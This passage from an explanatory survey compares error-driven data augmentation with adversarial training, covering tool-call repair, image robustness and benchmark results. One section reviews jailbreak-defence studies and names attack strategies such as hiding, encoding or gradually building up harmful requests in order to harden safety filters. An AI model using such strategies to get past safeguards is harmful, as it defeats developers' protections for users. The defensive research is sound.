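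Few-shot guided mixing, one of the baselines, scored only 6 to 19% on the held-out failures. Scores near chance are surprisingly poor for a variant of AugMix, which never scored below 29%, and they may partly reflect how the team ran the method. The method's operations cannot produce fog or blur, whereas in Ren's own test the failures came from the same operations that the repair mixed. This mismatch may have lowered the scores, but it doesn't by itself explain the gap with AugMix, whose operations can't produce fog or blur either.

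### New problems from wrong tool calls

When the failure is a piece of text, engineers can ask a second language model to write variants of it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LoopTool*, did this for tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that a language model sends to another program, such as a currency service. It names a function and fills in the function's arguments. The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and repeated the following cycle:

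1. Train the model by reinforcement learning. It attempts each problem 16 times and receives a reward of 1 when its call matches the label and 0 when it doesn't.
2. Run the trained model once more on every problem and collect the calls that differ from their labels.
3. Ask a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whether the call is wrong, the label is wrong, both are acceptable or neither is.
4. For each verified error, ask the larger model for four new problems of similar structure, with different user goals or circumstances. It receives the wrong call, the right call and a short analysis of the error.
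5. Check the new problems, first with fixed rules about functions and arguments, then with the larger model.
6. Mix the new problems with the failures and other examples, and train again.

LoopTool includes the third step because many apparent failures are labeling errors, as with generated images. In one problem, a user asked how the euro had moved against the dollar. The label had the dollar as the base currency, while the model's call correctly used the euro. LoopTool replaces such a label with the model's answer. Without this step, it would generate more problems that repeat the label's mistake.

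Failures and their variants made up less than half of the data in the second round. Of the 18,304 problems, 10% were failures and 36% were new problems made from them. Another 23% were problems the model had solved with low confidence, and the rest came from an unused part of the original collection.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and measured accuracy on BFCL-v3, a benchmark with 4,951 tests of tool use. The model's accuracy was 71.20% after the first round, before it had trained on any of these new problems.

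| Training data | Accuracy after round 2 | Accuracy after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.00% | 74.34% |
| Repeated failures in place of new problems | 72.38% | 73.43% |
| Low-confidence problems in place of new problems | 72.50% | 73.28% |
| No new problems | 71.50% | 73.12% |
| No check of the labels | 71.30% | 72.61% |

Training on new problems scored higher than training on repeated failures by 0.6 points in one round and 0.9 in the next. These differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. If all 4,951 tests counted equally, each score would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, though comparing two models on the same tests is more precise than that. The gain appeared in both rounds, which mildly supports the expansion. Checking the labels made a larger difference, 1.7 points in each round.

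More surprisingly, the model trained on repeated failures also did worse on those same failures than the model trained on variants. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model that had memorised the failures would have got them right. The likely reason is the way reinforcement learning uses rewards. The training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

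where $r_i$ is that attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from. It can repeat such a problem many times without improving. A variant that it solves once or twice in 16 attempts does give it a signal. Zhang and colleagues mention that very hard problems produce almost no update, but they did not test whether this explains the weakness of repetition.

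After four rounds the model scored 74.93%, compared with 66.34% for the original Qwen3-8B. More than half of that gain came from the first round. On six benchmarks unrelated to tool use, the final model beat the original on five and lost 0.35 points on the sixth, a test of general knowledge. Its two largest gains were ten points each on mathematics contests of 30 problems each, so each gain represents three more correct answers.

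### Describing a pattern before writing examples

LoopTool generates its variants from one failure at a time. But a single failure may be a fluke, and a recurring weakness is easier to recognise in a group of failures. Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, used both individual errors and groups of errors to improve Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model.

They first fine-tuned the small model on at most 1,000 examples and ran it on a separate validation set. They then asked a larger model to suggest a cause for each of 50 validation errors, and a program grouped the causes into two to ten clusters. The larger model described each cluster as a pattern, such as trouble with multi-step arithmetic, and wrote a strategy for producing examples that would address it. It then applied these strategies to ordinary training examples. The validation questions never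 entered the training data, so the small model could not memorise them.

The same system also wrote new examples from individual errors on the training set. A model from another developer scored the quality of every batch from 1 to 10, and the system rewrote batches that scored below 7. There were half as many new examples as original ones.

With 1,000 original examples, the new method raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning from 52.6 to 54.6% on science questions, from 28.3 to 30.3% on mathematics problems and from 60.4 to 63.6% on questions about a passage of text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose from 24.2 to 51.2%. Song and colleagues report an average relative gain of 32%, most of which comes from HellaSwag. HellaSwag offers four answers per question, so ordinary fine-tuning did no better than chance. AugGPT, which rewrites training examples without using the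 model's errors, reached 45.2% on the same test. The new method beat the best alternative on each task by between 0.4 and 3.8 points.

Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 3.8 points, while removing the individual errors lowered it by 2.7. On the science questions, removing the patterns lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and removing the individual errors lowered it by 1.8, so the individual errors seemed to matter more there. With test sets of about 500 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so some or all of these differences could be due to chance.

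### One observed attack per strategy

A year before these two studies, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tried the idea with even fewer failures. They worked on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Many chatbots have a safety filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful messages before they reach the main model. In their study, a failure case is an attack the filter lets through, and the correct output is "block".

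The researchers used six attack strategies, such as hiding a harmful request inside another task, encoding it, or leading up to it over several messages. For each strategy, they gave the system one successful attack. A language model summarised how the attack worked, then wrote about 1,000 variants that used the same approach to make other harmful requests. The researchers combined these with an equal number of harmless messages from ChatGPT users and fine-tuned the filter on them. They tested the filter in front of three language models.

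The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the six strategies to make different harmful requests from those in training. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies, which might use a different code or hide the request in a different kind of task. Peng and colleagues call these altered attacks "out-of-distribution", but each is a variant of a strategy that the filter had trained on. They did not test any wholly new strategies.

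They also measured how much the variants contributed. When they trained the filter on 1,000 variants per strategy, the average success rate over both groups of attacks was 1.3%. When they instead repeated the observed attacks to make an equally large training set, it was 12%. This is much stronger evidence against plain repetition than the small differences in LoopTool. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, but some stronger models did no better than weaker ones.

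Some of the variants were no longer attacks. One asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household items. Labeling such a variant "block" trains the filter to refuse a harmless request.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants, and all five increased refusals of harmless requests. The fine-tuned filter increased them the least, partly because the researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their old level. However, the harmless test messages came from the same collection as the harmless training messages, which the researchers acknowledge may have improved the results. That collection also excludes messages that automatic tools had judged inappropriate, and these probably include many harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The measured rate may therefore understate over-refusal on the subjects where it is most likely.

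This kind of repair can begin only after someone notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can recognise harmful answers after the model has sent them, but point out that this may be too late if a single answer can cause serious damage. The approach suits cases in which each failure does little harm and attackers need many attempts.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how long such a repair lasts, using ten months of dated conversations with real users. Detectors did poorly on attacks newer than their training data. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages. A second detection method missed 4.1% of attacks but caught some unfamiliar ones that the retrained detector had missed. A detector that learns from its own labels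 has no obvious way to correct the label when it confidently marks an attack as harmless, so a second method is useful even if it is less accurate overall.

Other researchers generate attacks without waiting for one to succeed. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) presents a model that hides harmful requests in varied scenarios, and trains further versions of that model to cover more phrasings. The filter can train on these requests before anyone uses them in practice. *DARWIN* (2026) is closer to adversarial training because its filter trains continuously against an attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, but that figure means little without the share of harmless messages it also blocks.

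### Did the repair reach the cause?

All of these methods depend on a guess about what the failures have in common. A wrong guess can still raise the scores, because extra training or more varied data may fix some failures whatever their cause. Held-out failures often don't show whether the guess was right, because they tend to share both the cause and the surface form of the failures used in the repair.

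A better test changes the surface features of the failures but keeps their cause. Peng and colleagues compared five methods, one of which used regular expressions to block messages containing particular patterns of characters. After one example of each strategy, this method cut the success of new attacks with the same strategies more than 15-fold, and it came closest to matching the fine-tuned filter. But it lost much more of its effectiveness than the filter did on attacks altered in this way, so the filter had evidently learned something more general than the wording of the examples.

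Ren and colleagues ran a similar test on images altered with three new mixtures of the same seven operations. The network repaired with failures and original images scored between 18.9 and 23.1% on the new mixtures, down from 27.2% on the familiar one. The network repaired with failures alone scored about 22% on all three. Adding the original images had helped slightly on the familiar mixture but hurt on two of the three new ones, so part of the repair was specific to the mixture it came from.

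Engineers can also test a repaired network on failures with a different cause and see whether the benefit disappears. Yu and colleagues repaired AllConvNet with failures from one type of corruption, and it improved by similar amounts on the others. They present this as an advantage, which it is for anyone who wants a generally robust network. But if a network repaired with fog failures improves about as much on noise, the repair probably didn't depend on anything particular to fog. Style transfer may just have made the network less sensitive to colour and texture.

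For text, engineers could test whether the diagnosis helps by deliberately giving the generator a wrong one, such as an error pattern from an unrelated task. They would ask for the same number of new examples and train a second model on them. If that model improved as much as the first, the diagnosis contributed nothing. LoopTool made a fairly similar comparison with low-confidence problems, and training on problems written from failures gave scores 0.5 and 1.1 points higher.

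In the earlier example of the misread stop sign, engineers might repair the network with hundreds of pictures of stop signs against a low sun. They can then check what it learned by showing it speed-limit signs in the same light. If the network has learned to cope with glare, it should read these better than before. If it has learned only that a sign against a low sun means "stop", it will misread speed-limit signs that it used to get right.

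## How does adversarial training work, and where does it differ?

Error-driven augmentation starts from failures that someone has observed or a generator has produced, whereas adversarial training needs only ordinary training examples and a perturbation set.

### The worst case as an objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

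$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The change $\delta$ adds a small positive or negative amount to each colour value, and $\Delta$ is the perturbation set. $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the changed photograph, measured against the original label. The inner maximum selects the change in $\Delta$ with the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from the data source $\mathcal{D}$, and training approximates it with the average over the training set. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this average lowest.

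A worst-case loss below a certain threshold would guarantee that no change in $\Delta$ can make the network misclassify a photograph. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, the threshold is about 0.69, because a lower loss means that this probability is above one half and the network must choose the correct label. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and a neural network's loss has many separate peaks within $\Delta$.

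### One training step

Mądry and colleagues searched for the maximum with PGD. On CIFAR-10, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, they let each value change by at most 8. One update of the weights works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Shift every colour value by a random amount within the limit.
3. Keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change with each colour value.
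4. Move each colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes a value more than 8 from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken seven steps.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

In symbols, each step of the search is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

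where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the perturbation set. Suppose that a colour value of 100 starts at 103 and that raising it always raises the loss. It moves to 105 and 107, then to 109, which the procedure cuts back to 108.

Adversarial training does not reuse the altered images after the update. When the same photograph comes up again, the search starts from a new random point and runs against the updated weights.

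Step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth losses and exact maxima, because the gradient at the worst input then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds, because their networks' functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In their experiments, though, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

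### How far to trust the search

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a simpler search three years earlier. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation set:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x,y)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to each value. They computed this change afresh for the current weights at each update and gave the original and altered images equal weight in the loss. Training this way cut an MNIST network's error on newly attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the network on random changes of the same size, and its error was still 86.2%. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, but the gradient's signs make them add up. The benefit therefore came from choosing harmful changes, not just from adding noise.

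A single step works well only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the perturbation set. With larger perturbation limits, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step changes learned to handle that narrow range of changes but had no resistance to PGD. Some newer single-step methods avoid this at the usual limits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one of them, N-FGSM, reached 22.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 8/255, compared with 23.78% for training with ten-step PGD. At 32/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to zero, while PGD training still gave 4.13%.

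PGD can miss failures too. Mądry and colleagues tested this by attacking several images from 100,000 random starting points each. The searches ended at many different altered images with similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find changes that raised the loss much further, although they could not rule out rare, isolated peaks in the loss.

Later tests of their CIFAR-10 network mostly support the conjecture. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, and RobustBench lists a network from the same work at 44.04% under AutoAttack. However, its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step search used in training, so the 13 extra steps broke about 4% more of the test images.

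The method also needs a large network, because a boundary that stays away from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks put every image in the same class, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

### Weighing clean against robust accuracy

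In the objective above, only altered images count, so an engineer has no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, addressed this by splitting the robust error into two parts. One is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any change. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an allowed change to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

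$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, and $L$ compares it with the label in the first term and with the output on the altered image in the second. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second penalises any change in the answer when the image changes slightly, whether or not the answer was right, and $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

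Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with several values of $1/\lambda$. At 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 26.53%. At 1, the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. The second increase in $1/\lambda$ improved robust accuracy less than the first and reduced clean accuracy more.

On a larger network, the original method had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES improved both with $1/\lambda=1$, to 88.64% and 49.14%. With $1/\lambda=6$, it reached 56.61% robust accuracy but only 84.92% clean accuracy. The stronger AutoAttack later reduced its robust accuracy at this setting to 53.08%, still well above the 44.04% for Mądry's network.

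The second term doesn't use the label, so engineers can also apply it to unlabelled images. This is an advantage over error-driven augmentation, which needs a correct label for every failure it adds.

### The objective with stored failures

Error-driven augmentation has an ordinary average as its objective. With $n$ original examples and $m$ stored failures $(\tilde{x}_j,\tilde{y}_j)$, training solves

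$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n+m}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(\theta,\tilde{x}_j,\tilde{y}_j)\Big]$$

This formula contains no maximum. The stored failures came from a search of the old weights, and they stay the same while $\theta$ changes. Training can therefore lower the loss on every stored failure while raising it on similar inputs that were not stored. In adversarial training, the worst change depends on the current weights, so a new weakness within the perturbation set raises the loss once the search finds it.

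The two methods are the same if engineers regenerate the failures before every update, using the current weights and the same perturbation set as adversarial training. They must also make one altered input from each training example, using the change that gives the highest loss and keeping the original label. The second sum is then the objective of Mądry and colleagues, computed on the training set. The two sums together give the equal mixture of original and altered images that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

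A smaller difference is that error-driven augmentation usually keeps only inputs that the network gets wrong, while adversarial training also uses the worst version of an image that the network still gets right. Training on those images can move the decision boundary further away from them before any error occurs. Engineers would have to keep them in error-driven augmentation as well to make the two methods match exactly.

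Repeating error-driven augmentation in rounds falls between training on a fixed store of errors and searching for new ones at every update. The car detector, for example, was searched again after each retraining. Experiments would have to show whether frequent searches are worth the extra computation, but a very small classifier is enough to show what can go wrong with a fixed store.

### An example with two weights

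A linear classifier with weights $(3,-4)$ multiplies two input numbers by these weights and adds the results to get a score. It answers "positive" if the score is above zero. For the input $(1,0.5)$, the score is $3\times1-4\times0.5=1$, so the classifier answers "positive", which is correct.

Now let each input number move by up to 0.2. The score falls fastest if the first number goes down and the second goes up, which gives the point $(0.8,0.7)$ and a score of $2.4-2.8=-0.4$. For a linear classifier, no search is necessary, because Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the single gradient step finds the exact worst case. The lowest score in the set is

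$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2-\varepsilon\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big)$$

which here is $1-0.2\times7=-0.4$.

An engineer stores the failure $(0.8,0.7)$ with the label "positive" and retrains. The new weights might be $(-1,3)$, which classify both the original input and the stored failure correctly. But the worst change is now in the opposite direction, and the score at $(1.2,0.3)$ is $-0.3$. Weights of $(1,1)$ would also have fitted both points, with no failure anywhere in the set.

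| Weights | Score at (1, 0.5) | Score at (0.8, 0.7) | Score at (1.2, 0.3) | Lowest score in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The original classifier scored 2.4 at $(1.2,0.3)$, so the repair created the failure there. Even an exhaustive search for the original classifier's failures would have missed it.

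More training on the same two points may not help. With weights of $(-10,30)$, the classifier gives the same answers as with $(-1,3)$, but its scores are ten times as large. A common loss for this kind of classifier is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score of a positive example. The average loss on the two known points is then about 0.003, so training on them has almost no loss left to reduce. The loss at $(1.2,0.3)$, which the adversarial objective would use, is about 3.

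This example shows only that the stored failure doesn't rule out the bad solution, $(-1,3)$. Retraining on that failure could just as well lead to $(1,1)$, and the usual training algorithms tend to find boundaries that leave some room around the data.

Repeating the search would solve the problem here. A linear score is always lowest at a corner of the square of allowed inputs, and the square has four corners. If each search finds the worst corner and each retraining fits every stored point, the engineer needs at most four stored failures to make the whole square safe. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its perturbation set has $2^{3072}$ corners, too many to store. A neural network's worst case also need not be at a corner. If a repair works on images, most of the failures it prevents must therefore be at points that were never stored.

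### Search, labels and cost

The table compares the methods in their usual forms.

| | Error-driven augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of failures | Observed errors or the output of a generator | Training examples, altered to raise the loss |
| Timing of the search | Before retraining, sometimes again between rounds | At every update |
| Allowed changes | Anything the generator can produce, including a new scene | Changes in the perturbation set, usually very small |
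| Labels | From people, the generator's settings or the seed | From the original example |
| Computing cost | A search and a retraining in each round | About nine times ordinary training with a ten-step search |
| Promise | Low loss on the original data and stored failures | Low loss under the worst changes the search finds near training examples |

The compute figure comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Adversarial training takes ten search steps before each weight update, and each step runs the image through the network and computes a gradient. In error-driven augmentation, the amount of computation depends mostly on how hard failures are to find, and it grew with every search of the car detector. That method also needed someone to write a scene generator, while adversarial training's limit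 on each colour value takes one line of code.

Adversarial training reuses each image's original label after altering the image, on the assumption that a small change never alters what a picture shows. This assumption sometimes fails. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In one case, people no longer agreed that an altered picture of a horse showed a horse.

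Images with doubtful labels matter more as networks improve, as do mislabelled images from generators. The best network still got about 26% of the images wrong under attack. If the 10% estimate is right, more than a third of these apparent failures may have doubtful labels, and training harder on them could teach the network to give wrong answers.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, the network with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was still one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 94.78% and 0%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked the 2024 network first in June. A stronger network may exist outside the list, whose newest entry dates from 2024 according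 to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks.

Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, with 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) created it in *MeanSparse* by modifying Bartoldson's network after training. They added an operation that replaces each of the network's internal values with its average whenever the two are close. Small changes near the average then don't affect the output, which blocks some attacks. But the gradient there is also zero, so an attack that follows gradients may stop because it has no direction to follow, even though a harmful change exists.

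The 75.28% is the accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also reports an attack adapted to this defence, which approximates the added operation when computing gradients. This attack reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network, so the apparent record was probably due to a weakness in the test. The accuracy of another network on the list dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% under attack with changes made against a related network.

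Much of the progress since Mądry's 44.04% has come from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues used a version of TRADES with ten-step PGD and trained on 300 million synthetic images from generative models. These images were meant to give the search many more starting points, and were not chosen because a network had failed on them. Generated data and adversarial training can therefore work together. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, even though the network only sorts tiny photographs into ten classes.

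More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance on attacked images. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but the computation would be impractical even if the estimate were much too high. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. In Bunzel's comparison of networks with the same or similar architectures, the average drop on CIFAR-10 was 7.59 percentage points.

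### A rare vehicle

Suppose a car's camera photographs a three-wheeled delivery van, a type of vehicle absent from the training data. Adversarial training changes each training photograph by at most a few brightness levels per colour value, which is too little to turn a picture of a lorry or a motorcycle into a picture of the van. The van photograph therefore lies outside every perturbation set searched during training, so the worst-case loss on the training images puts no limit on the loss for the van.

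A network could be robust to every small change to the new photograph and still be wrong, if it labels the van a motorcycle each time. Having a few vans in the training data might not be enough to prevent this, because the objective averages over all the photographs and rare ones have little effect on it.

An adversarially trained network can become much less accurate when the changes are of the same kind as in training but slightly larger. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 30% of each pixel's brightness range. Its accuracy under attack dropped sharply when they raised the limit slightly.

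Error-driven augmentation works much better for the van. Engineers can photograph the van or add it to a scene generator, then train the network on images of it in different places and lighting. But they can do this only after someone thinks of the van or the network misidentifies one.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

Neither method can prove that no failures remain. If engineers test 10,000 random scenes from a generator and find no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million such scenes. This bound applies only to scenes drawn in the same way from the same generator.

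In adversarial training, PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a proof of robustness needs an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, had an accuracy of 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one random start. With 100 steps and 20 starts, its accuracy fell to 89.3%, and a longer search might lower it further.

Other methods can calculate an upper bound on the damage that any allowed change could do. RobustBench lists one network trained with such a bound in mind. It provably classifies at least 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any change within the limit, and it classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the best ordinary networks. The proof also covers only small changes to those test images, so it wouldn't apply to a photograph of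 the van.

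## Does it matter whether failures are collected once or sought throughout training?

In the two-weight classifier example, training on one stored failure could create another nearby. To find out how much this matters for real networks, Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) compared training image classifiers on a fixed set of failures with searching for failures throughout training. Their search tool, SENSEI, described in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for harmful changes that a camera might produce, such as a tilted, shifted or darker picture.

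### How SENSEI searches

SENSEI uses the same min-max objective as adversarial training but a different set of perturbations. It can rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to 10% of its size, shear it slightly, zoom by up to 10%, move every colour value up or down by at most 32 out of 255, and change the contrast by up to 20%. Most of these changes far exceed the usual limit of 8 per colour value, but a person would normally still give the picture the same label.

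A variant of an image is a short list of settings, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels". SENSEI keeps a population of variants for each training image, usually ten. The first epoch, or pass through the training data, uses the original images. In each later epoch, SENSEI does the following for every image:

1. Make ten new variants from the current population. Some are copies with one setting changed at random, and others join part of one list of settings to part of another. All settings must stay within the limits.
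2. Apply each list of settings to the original image, and compute the current network's loss with the original label.
3. Train on the variant with the highest loss in place of the original image.
4. Keep the variants with the highest losses as the starting population for the next epoch.

SENSEI uses a genetic search, which imitates mutation, crossover and selection in evolution. The network's weights usually change only a little from one epoch to the next, so settings that caused a high loss last time are likely to do so again, and the search can improve on them instead of starting over. SENSEI applies the settings to the original image each time, so the changes do not accumulate until the image is unrecognisable.

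### Why it does not follow gradients

PGD works badly for finding the worst rotation or shift. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a grid search that tries 775 combinations of angle and position for every image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.6%, 200 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 62.7%, while grid search reduced it to 2.8%. Picking the worst of just ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%.

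When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and can miss a much higher one that may be only a few degrees away. This matters less for small pixel changes, where Mądry and colleagues found peaks of similar height. Grid search does not get stuck on low peaks, and 775 combinations of angle and shift seem to be enough. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly further.

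Trying 775 combinations for every image in every epoch would make training far too slow. Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten random combinations each time and trained on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-ten method takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it gave 69.2% accuracy under grid search, compared with 58.9% for training on one random variant each time.

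The difference was larger on ImageNet. Training on random variants raised accuracy under grid search only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 66.0%. Worst-of-ten training reached 52.8% under grid search and kept clean accuracy at 76.1%.

### Results on 15 networks

Gao and colleagues tested SENSEI on 15 networks and five datasets: German traffic signs, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, house numbers, and faces labelled by age and gender. They ran each experiment five times. An image counted towards robust accuracy only if the network classified it correctly under every combination of changes in the test.

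With rotation, shift and shear, robust accuracy averaged 4.8% after standard training, 65.8% with random variants, 75.3% with the worst of ten and 79.9% with SENSEI. With all six changes, the averages on the 13 networks that did not classify faces were 0.5%, 43.8%, 59.4% and 66.0%, in the same order. SENSEI scored highest on every network in both tests.

Random variants need no search and still produced about four fifths of SENSEI's improvement with three changes. SENSEI's lead over worst-of-ten training is smaller, but SENSEI also uses its search time better. When Gao and colleagues varied the population size on three networks, SENSEI with five variants per image did at least as well on each as worst-of-ten training, and took about half as long as SENSEI with ten. Larger populations added little. On one CIFAR-10 network, going from 10 to 30 variants raised robust accuracy from 67.9% to 70.1%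 but made training take 2.7 times as long.

Clean accuracy rose on four datasets, for example from 88.0 to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.7 to 97.4% on traffic signs. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 92.8 to 89.5%, which increased the error rate by almost half. The standard networks had trained without any augmentation, so the gains may come from more varied images rather than from the search. In Engstrom's CIFAR-10 experiment, where the standard network had already trained on randomly cropped images, worst-of-ten training lowered clean accuracy from 92.6 to 91.3%.

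### Retraining on a fixed set

For the comparison with a fixed set, Gao and colleagues trained each network in the ordinary way, then generated as many variants of each image as SENSEI would try during its training run, which might be 1,000. They added the variant of each image with the highest loss to the training data and trained the network for five more epochs. The table gives average robust accuracy, in per cent, under rotation, shift and shear.

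| Dataset | Standard training | Random variants | Fixed failures | Worst of ten | SENSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 57.4 | 43.7 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| Faces | 28.7 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| House numbers | 0.6 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 80.2 |

SENSEI beat the fixed set by 10 to 12 points on four datasets and by 27 on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues attribute this to choosing new variants in each epoch, but the two methods also differed in other ways. One of their CIFAR-10 networks trained for 200 epochs, so SENSEI could train it on up to 199 altered versions of each photograph, while a network repaired with the fixed set trained five times on one altered version of each.

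On CIFAR-10, random variants beat the fixed failures by almost 14 points without any search, so about half of SENSEI's lead over them could come from more variety and longer training. On traffic signs, Fashion-MNIST and house numbers, the fixed failures beat random variants by 3 to 5 points despite the short training, so choosing harmful variants evidently helps somewhat even when it is done only once.

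Worst-of-ten training and random augmentation both train on one new variant of each image per epoch. Random augmentation picks the variant at random, while worst-of-ten training picks the one of ten with the highest loss on the current network. Selecting by loss improved results by 5 to 12 points, but this doesn't show that the selection has to use the current network rather than the original one. Researchers could test that by storing hundreds of the original network's failures for each image and training on them for as long as SENSEI trains.

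All of these networks were also tested on the same kinds of change they trained on, within the same limits. This is fair to both methods, but the gains may not extend to other kinds of change. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which Gao and colleagues filled with black. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black corners and tested with corners filled by reflecting the image, or vice versa. If such a small detail matters, high robust accuracy under rotation is weak evidence that a network can handle snow or a dirty lens.

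### Skipping the easy images

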